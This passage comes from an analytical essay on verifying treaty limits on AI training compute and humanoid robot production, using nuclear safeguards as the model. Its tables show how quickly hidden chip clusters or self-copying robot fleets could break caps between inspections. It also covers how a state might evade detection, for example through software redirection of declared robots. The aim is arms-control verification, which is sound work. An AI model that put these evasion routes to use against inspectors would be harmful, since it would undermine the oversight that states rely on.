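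Commercial secrecy seems to matter less than the other technical features. Votkinsk made some of the most secret weapons in the Soviet Union, but inspectors could do their job without going inside. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle when the evidence is only inside the building, as it is for biological research, robot software and AI training.

Political will mattered most in the end. Votkinsk was as easy to monitor in December 2009 as it had been the year before, but Russia no longer accepted an arrangement that put inspectors only on its own territory. A treaty covering only robots could start with the same imbalance, because most of the factory gates would be in China, whose companies make most of the world's humanoids.

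Limits on computing power would be lopsided in the other direction. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply China had only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so Chinese inspectors would have much more to watch in the United States than Americans would in China. An agreement covering both robots and chips might therefore be easier to negotiate than one on robots alone, because each government could inspect what it most wanted to check, though each would also have to let foreign inspectors into the industry where it was ahead.

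## How long a hidden violation takes to matter

Inspectors need to catch only the violations that would change the balance between states, and early enough for other governments to respond. A secret training run can finish in days, while a secret robot factory needs years to make much difference, so inspectors seem to have more time to detect violations of limits on robots. This reasoning works for a factory that adds robots at a steady rate. It is weaker if the robots build more robots, and it fails if a state switches robots it has already declared to a different use.

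### The nuclear standard

The idea comes from nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The agreement text gives their objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" (quoted in Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

The IAEA, the international nuclear inspectorate, quantifies this objective in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022). A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into a bomb's metal parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

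| Material diverted | Conversion time (IAEA) | Detection goal in 2005 (Cochran) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of the same materials | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran points out that a one-month goal is too slow for metal that a state can turn into bomb parts in 10 days. He finds the 10 days realistic because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argues that even prompt detection would leave too little time to act, since the IAEA's staff could not report to its board, and the board to the UN Security Council, before the parts were ready.

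AI agreements have no equivalent of the 8 kg figure for plutonium. Physics determines roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model or how many robots would upset the balance between two countries.

### Days for a training run

The table gives illustrative calculations, which assume that each H100 can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The time in seconds is the total number of operations divided by (number of chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>).

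| Hidden H100s | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites might reliably find, could exceed the strictest proposed cap in three days. A cluster of 100 chips, which doesn't look distinctive from outside, could exceed it in under ten months. Either run could start and finish between yearly inspections.

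Inspectors enforcing a strict cap therefore can't rely on catching the run in progress. They have to find the chips beforehand, just as nuclear inspectors track plutonium instead of waiting for someone to machine it into weapon parts. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would give inspectors more time, because 1,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach it, but it would also permit training runs 100 times larger.

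Breaking the cap doesn't necessarily change the balance, though, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous. They note that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. By the same illustrative arithmetic, 10,000 hidden chips could repeat that run in nine days, but the result would be no better than a model anyone can already download. A violation that changed the balance would probably take longer than the three days needed to break the cap.

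Better algorithms could remove that margin. Today, 10,000 hidden chips would need 290 days to train a certain model. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, the same chips will need only three days to train it a little over four years from now. A cheater could also save time by further training a published model. The draft treaty caps that training at 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which 100 hidden chips could reach in 29 days.

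A violation discovered late is also harder to correct for AI models than for robots, because the owner may have copied a finished model before inspectors seize the chips. Inspectors who find a robot factory late can still dismantle the robots they locate.

### Years for a steady robot line

A hidden violation of a given size matters much less once legal production has grown. Suppose a hidden line makes 500 humanoids a month, or 6,000 a year. That is 38% of the roughly 16,000 made worldwide in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). It is only 6% of the 100,000 that a Chinese official expected his country to make in 2026.

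After five years the line would have made 30,000 robots, and it would take 167 years to make a million. If each of the 30,000 worked around the clock and replaced four full-time workers, they would do the work of 120,000 people, in a country whose workforce may number hundreds of millions.

Agility Robotics' RoboFab in the United States is about this size, at 70,000 square feet (6,500 m²). Its target is 10,000 humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière discount to about 6,000. They estimate its current output at 150 to 500, so a building of the right size doesn't guarantee the production. RoboFab also plans to employ 500 people, and a secret plant with that many staff would have 500 potential whistleblowers.

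### When robots build the robots

A fleet that copies itself grows exponentially. If it starts with N<sub>0</sub> robots and doubles every T years, it reaches N robots after T × log<sub>2</sub>(N/N<sub>0</sub>) years. Growing from 1,000 robots to a million takes about ten doublings, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The times below are again illustrative.

| Doubling time | 1,000 to 10,000 robots | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 1 million |
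|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 6 months | 20 months | 3.3 years | 5 years |
| 3 months | 10 months | 20 months | 2.5 years |

The fleet stays small for most of this time, and half of the final million robots appear during the last doubling. If inspectors noticed the fleet at 100,000 robots, they would have 3.3 years before it reached a million at the slowest growth rate and ten months at the fastest.

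Suppose inspectors had a 20% chance each year of discovering the operation. They would have an 89% chance of finding it within ten years and a 43% chance within two and a half. If governments then needed a year to respond, the chances of finding it early enough would fall to 87% and 28%. For a three-day training run, the chance of finding it before it ended would be about 0.2%. Inspectors would therefore be more likely to catch a hidden robot operation in time than a training run, but with fast copying they would probably still be too late.

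### Published doubling times

No one has published an estimate of how fast a hidden fleet could copy itself. The available figures describe either a fully automated economy or ordinary factories run by people.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year | 2017 US production methods, no new technology, maximum reinvestment |
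| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years | As above |
| The same, reinvesting half its output | 20 months | The rest goes to consumption |
| The same, without fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 | Today's costs for solar, batteries and nuclear power |
| Humanoid production (Denain and Rivière) | 6 months | Trend from 2022 to 2025, from a tiny base |
| Production of four-legged robots | 10 months | Same period |
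| Production of robot arms | About 8 years | Same period, mature market |
| Production of arms, drones and wheeled robots after a surge in demand | 10–16 months | Growth speeds up as much as in comparable past cases |

Denain and Rivière distrust their own six-month figure because most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing rather than useful work. They also mostly leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to speed up production after the first few waves. Binder includes that effect, but his figure is for a whole economy that makes its own steel, electricity and machine tools.

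RoboFab's figures may explain why the two approaches differ. Making 6,000 robots a year with 500 staff would mean one robot per employee per month. As a rough illustration, a robot as capable as an employee could therefore assemble a copy of itself in about a month if someone else supplied the parts. A three-month doubling time is conceivable for assembly alone. If the fleet also had to make its own parts, machines and power, Binder's one to two years would be a better guide, and a state could hardly hide the mines and power plants.

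### What would slow the copying

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the compact gears in robot joints. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, one of the three main types, and that a humanoid needs six of them. Even if all of them went to humanoids, that supply would support at most 500,000 robots a year.

For illustration, the hidden line making 6,000 robots would use 36,000 of these reducers, or 1.2% of the world's annual output, which ordinary errors in the records could conceal. A fleet growing from 500,000 to a million robots would use 3 million reducers, a full year of world output. Growing that much in three months would require reducers at four times the rate the world makes them. A hidden fleet would run short of reducers, or attract attention by buying them, long before it reached a million robots.

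This bottleneck could ease, however. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged. But more dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would make the bottleneck worse.

Energy limits are a stronger objection to Binder's forecast for the whole economy than to estimates of how fast a hidden fleet could grow. Starting from today's economy, he expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. He thinks minerals are less of a problem, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. His one-year figure is optimistic in that it leaves out the rising cost of extraction.

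The robots alone would need too little raw material for a shortage to stop the fleet or reveal it. In another illustrative calculation, a million humanoids weighing 60 kg each would contain 60,000 tonnes of material, about as much as 40,000 cars. A plant that makes 200,000 cars a year uses that much in about ten weeks.

### Sudden redirection

The argument that harm from robots builds up slowly depends on the cheater starting with few robots, but a country with a large legal fleet could start with many. Suppose, for illustration, that it has declared 500,000 humanoids, all within the rules, and loads software that sets 10% of them to building robots. Those 50,000 equal more than eight years of output from the hidden line. Growing from 50,000 to a million would take 4.3 doublings, which is 4.3 years at one doubling a year, or 13 months at one every three months.

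If the new task were military or police work, the fleet wouldn't need to grow, so the harm could begin on the day of the update.

Nuclear safeguards distinguish between protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material that gradually add up to a significant quantity, and abrupt diversion, in which it takes the whole amount at once. Regular accounting can reveal protracted diversion, and the IAEA schedules additional checks during the year to detect abrupt diversion. Yearly counts of robots might likewise reveal a hidden production line that draws parts from declared factories, but they would not reveal a software update.

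The closest nuclear precedent is the takeover of a declared enrichment plant. Cochran quotes the analyst Marvin Miller, who warned that a state could seize a safeguarded plant that makes reactor fuel and reconfigure it to make weapons-grade uranium. After that, a centrifuge plant typically reaches full production within hours, while an older gaseous diffusion plant takes months. The equipment a treaty permits therefore determines how much warning other governments get. In this respect, general-purpose humanoids are more like centrifuges, and robots built for only one job are more like diffusion plants.

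Robots probably could not switch to building robots as quickly as the precedent suggests. A warehouse robot would need suitable tools, a supply of parts and software good enough for delicate assembly. Its warehouse work would also stop, so if 50,000 robots were diverted, customers might notice before inspectors did.

The same weakness is more severe for declared chips. A legal data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in seven hours. In their draft, Scher and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring and on-site inspectors. An equally strict regime for robots would require monitoring a fleet spread over thousands of workplaces.

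### Leaving the treaty openly

A state might violate the limits openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones. They write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if states scrapped their AI chips and the industry that makes them. Their draft treaty lets states keep both for the economic benefits, so a state that withdrew could start a forbidden training run immediately. To limit the advantage of withdrawing, the treaty's executive council could cap annual chip production and would have to unanimously approve any sale of chip-making equipment between members.

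Negotiators of a robot treaty would face the same choice about the factories it allowed to remain. Denain and Rivière estimate that China could build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months if cost were not a constraint. In most Western countries a new one takes two years or more, though American companies can refit a car plant in 6 to 10 months. So a country could keep its robot fleet small, pass every inspection and still be less than a year from mass production.

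Production could also grow quickly afterward. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They model a commercial boom rather than a broken treaty, so a country acting alone, starting from production that a treaty had kept low, would probably make fewer. The historical precedents are mixed. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

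A country that withdraws from the limits warns everyone on the first day, unlike one that produces in secret, so its rivals can start building too. How much the warning helps depends on how fast they can follow. Binder calculates that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.
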